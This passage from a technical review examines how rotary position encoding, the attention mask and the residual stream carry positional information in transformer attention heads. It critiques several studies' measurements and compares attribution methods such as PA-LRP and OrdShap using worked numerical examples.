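| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0143 | 2.88 times | 2.71 times | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.0153 | 3.24 times | 2.42 times | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0182 | 2.14 times | 2.12 times | 12% |

They attribute whatever leakage remains without the mask to the residual stream, and the rest to the mask. By this measure, the mask accounts for 80% of the leakage in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral for queries in the first five positions. The leakage drops quickly after that and is small beyond about 25 tokens. In Llama, it is 0.296 for the first five positions, 0.032 for positions 12 to 24 and 0.016 for positions 25 to 49.

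Ruscio and colleagues interpret the increase in R² without rotation as evidence that the rotation normally obscures positional content in the queries and keys. The increase may also come from the measure itself, because R² is a share of the total variance and switching off the rotation removes much of the variance that comes from the offset. The same effect of absolute position then makes up a larger share of what remains.

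### Can the two sources be separated?

The division between mask and residual stream assumes that their contributions are additive, which Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. For positions 5 to 11 in Llama, leakage was slightly higher without the mask (0.090) than with it (0.080), so the formula would give the mask a negative share, although the researchers consider the difference within the margin of error.

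They support the assumption by pointing out that the two ways of disabling the rotation give nearly identical results. In Qwen, though, they give 3.24 and 2.42 times the original leakage, which isn't very close. Both tests also leave the mask in place, so they can't show whether its contribution adds to that of the residual stream.

The softmax still depends on position after the mask is removed, because every query attends to the same number of tokens but at different offsets. In a five-token version of the repeated-token example, the query at position 0 has a weight of 0.876 on its own token, while the query at position 4 has 0.171, although both denominators have five terms. Some of the leakage assigned to the residual stream may therefore come from the edges of the text.

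*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) studies four rotary image models in which the rotations are the only source of positional information. With the rotations in place, the models recover absolute position from the edge of the image. When the researchers removed all the rotations, they could no longer read a patch's position from the models' internal vectors better than chance.

The reported figures also conflict with each other. Without the mask, Llama keeps 50% to 70% of its leakage in every layer, so the average over all layers can't be 35%. Qwen keeps 15% to 30% in each layer but only 9% overall, and Mistral keeps about 50% or more in each layer but only 12% overall. The paper is also unclear about what the regression measured. It says the regression was on scores before the softmax, but removing the mask can't change those scores in the first layer. Since the leakage in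 Mistral's first layer fell by about half, the regression probably used attention weights. The algebra proves that the mask contributes, but these measurements don't establish how much.

To test the role of the start token, Ruscio and colleagues replaced its embedding with that of a random token. In Llama without the mask, this removed 40% of the leakage in the first five positions. But without the mask, the first token can attend to later ones, so its vector no longer depends only on its own embedding. The test therefore doesn't isolate the mechanism they propose, and the other 60% of the leakage remains unexplained.

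They also tried to remove positional information from the residual stream by deleting the direction that best predicts position. This lowered the average leakage by only 3%, while switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. Subtracting a single direction would therefore probably fail to remove position from content relevance.

### What heads use the rotation for

Some positional information reaches the scores without the rotation, and heads also use rotated components to recognize content. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define two extreme kinds of head. A positional head's score for a position doesn't depend on the word there, and a symbolic head's score for a word doesn't depend on its position. They prove that a head can be both only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score.

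To measure how positional or symbolic real heads are, they swapped blocks of text and checked whether the attention stayed in place (positional) or followed the words (symbolic). The text consisted of 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. In Gemma 2 2B, early heads were mostly positional and later heads more symbolic.

They also scored each pair of rotating components separately. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, fairly fast pairs behaved positionally, and the fastest pairs in some heads spread attention almost evenly. Barbero and colleagues had found this pattern in particular heads of Gemma 7B, and these results extend it to every head.

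One of those heads combines both uses. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Barbero and colleagues believe that its fast components detect the previous position and its slow ones find the start token. PA-LRP would give half of the relevance to the rotation in both cases.

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, explains another use of slow components. Let φ be the angle from a head's average query to its average key in one pair of components, measured counterclockwise. If the pair turns by θ per token, its average contribution to the score at distance p is

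|q|·|k|·cos(φ − pθ)

Jonasson calls the pair a rotary offset feature if this contribution stays below its starting value at every distance up to the model's maximum text length, p_max. The pair must not complete a full turn within that length, so θ < 2π/p_max. Its contribution falls until the angle reaches 180 degrees, then rises again, and returns to its starting value after a total turn of 2φ − 2π. This gives the second condition:

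φ > π + p_max·θ/2

Phi-1, a small language model from Microsoft, accepts 2,048 tokens. One of its pairs turns by 0.001 radians per token, or 117 degrees over the full length, so φ must be above about 239 degrees. If φ is 250 degrees and both vectors have length 1, the contribution starts at −0.342, falls to −1 at a distance of about 1,222 tokens and ends at −0.678.

In a head that Jonasson examined closely, this pair hardly affects nearby tokens, because it lowers their scores by almost the same amount and a constant shift doesn't change the softmax output. It lowers the scores of distant tokens further, which stops the head from attending to them when the faster pairs have completed full rotations and line up again.

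Across Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 92% to 100% of the pairs with unusually large keys rotated slowly enough to be offset features, compared with only about 30% of all pairs. The condition on φ held for 66% to 100% of the pairs with large keys, and for at least 84% when Jonasson relaxed it by 0.1 radians.

The same slow pair also helps determine which tokens become attention sinks. In the Phi-1 head, the pair's contribution was positive for the keys of only two of more than 800 tokens, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, and both became sinks. The rotation barely affects which tokens these are, because their keys differ from the others in direction before rotation.

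### When a query contains a distance

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a rotary model with 12 layers and one head per layer on two puzzles. In the number puzzle, each number sets how many places to step back. In the letter puzzle, each step goes to an earlier pair that begins with a given letter. Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number puzzle needed both kinds of head, while the letter puzzle needed only symbolic ones.

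A positional head can solve one step of the number puzzle the same way a head can handle "next" and "nextnext", by turning the query of "2" to match the key two places back. The trained model's vectors had a similar arrangement. W_Q computes the distance from the token "2", so the distance is part of the query's content, and the rotation only makes it possible to apply that distance.

This method gets worse as texts grow longer. To tell n positions apart, a single pair must turn by no more than 360/n degrees per token. For vectors of length 1, the best score then exceeds the next best by at most 1 − cos(360°/n), which is 0.076 for 16 tokens and 0.002 for 100. In the experiments, the model trained on the letter puzzle stayed above 90% accuracy on texts of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length. The model trained on the number puzzle barely worked on longer texts.

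### What relevance on the rotation leaves out

Relevance assigned to content may therefore be partly positional. For example, the query of "2" directs attention by distance, and a vector in a later layer may partly encode how far its token is from the start. The mask also changes how much relevance the values receive, and PA-LRP does not separate that effect from the contribution of the words.

Relevance credited to the rotation may also partly reflect content, as it did when swapping two values changed PA-LRP's positional map. The rotation gets the same fixed share of relevance even in a symbolic head, whose scores would hardly change if the words moved. These are inferences from how the heads work, because none of these studies ran a relevance method. *LLM Biases* (2026) uses a simplified formula for the attention score in its analysis of RoPE, because content and distance are hard to separate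 in the exact formula.

### Measuring position by moving tokens

One can move the tokens and see how the output changes, instead of dividing relevance inside the model. This captures the influence of position by every route, including the attention mask and the residual stream.

In the earlier two-token head with an output of 2.70, the nearer token, A, has a value of 4, and the farther one, B, has a value of 1. Swapping their positions lowers A's score from 4.598 to 0.598, leaves B's at 4.330, and reduces the output to 1.07. Before discarding negative values, PA-LRP assigns the rotations in this head a total relevance of only 0.05.

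*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an attribution method. It computes a Shapley value for each token at each position the token could occupy, averaged over all orders of the other tokens. A token's value importance is the average of these Shapley values across positions. Its position importance is the slope of a straight line fitted to them, which is positive if the token raises the output more when it comes later.

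In the two-token head, suppose that removing a token means blocking attention to it, and that the output is 0 when both are gone. OrdShap then gives:

| Token | Contribution in the earlier place | Contribution in the later place | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.035 | 2.850 | 2.44 | 0.815 |
| B | −0.150 | −0.965 | −0.56 | −0.815 |

The contributions in the original order are 2.850 and −0.150, which add up to the output of 2.70. The value importances add up to 1.88, the average output over both orders, so they describe what the tokens contribute in a typical order, which may not be the order someone wants explained.

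Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on hospital records and film reviews. One model predicted whether a patient would stay in hospital for at least three days. For one patient, an ordinary Shapley method gave a bedside glucose test high importance, while OrdShap attributed most of the test's effect to its late position in the record. When they moved items in the direction OrdShap indicated, the model's confidence in its prediction generally rose or stayed the same. Moving items according to other methods' scores usually lowered it, but those scores were not designed to indicate a direction.

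Hill and colleagues found that moving whole sentences in IMDB film reviews hardly changed a model's predictions. Three of the four language models in the PA-LRP experiments also classified IMDB reviews, so position may have mattered little in those tests. However, word order within a sentence could still matter, and Hill and colleagues used DistilBERT, a different model that has no rotary encoding.

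An exact calculation would cover every subset of tokens in every order, so OrdShap uses sampling and still needs many runs of the model. Shuffled text is also unlike a language model's training data, and shuffling can change the meaning. If "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog", a change in the output may be correct because the sentence means something else. Earlier methods avoid shuffling but measure different things. PoSHAP, for example, averages ordinary attributions at each position over a whole test set, so it can't show how moving a word would change the output for a particular text.

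In a rotary model, the test suggested earlier for PA-LRP could separate the effect of the rotation from that of the mask. Changing the position numbers while leaving the tokens in order alters the rotation but not the mask. If the tokens are instead reordered but keep their old numbers, each pair keeps its offset, so the rotation between them is unchanged, but the mask lets different tokens attend to each other. Running both tests on the same texts would show how much of position's effect on the output depends on the rotation.
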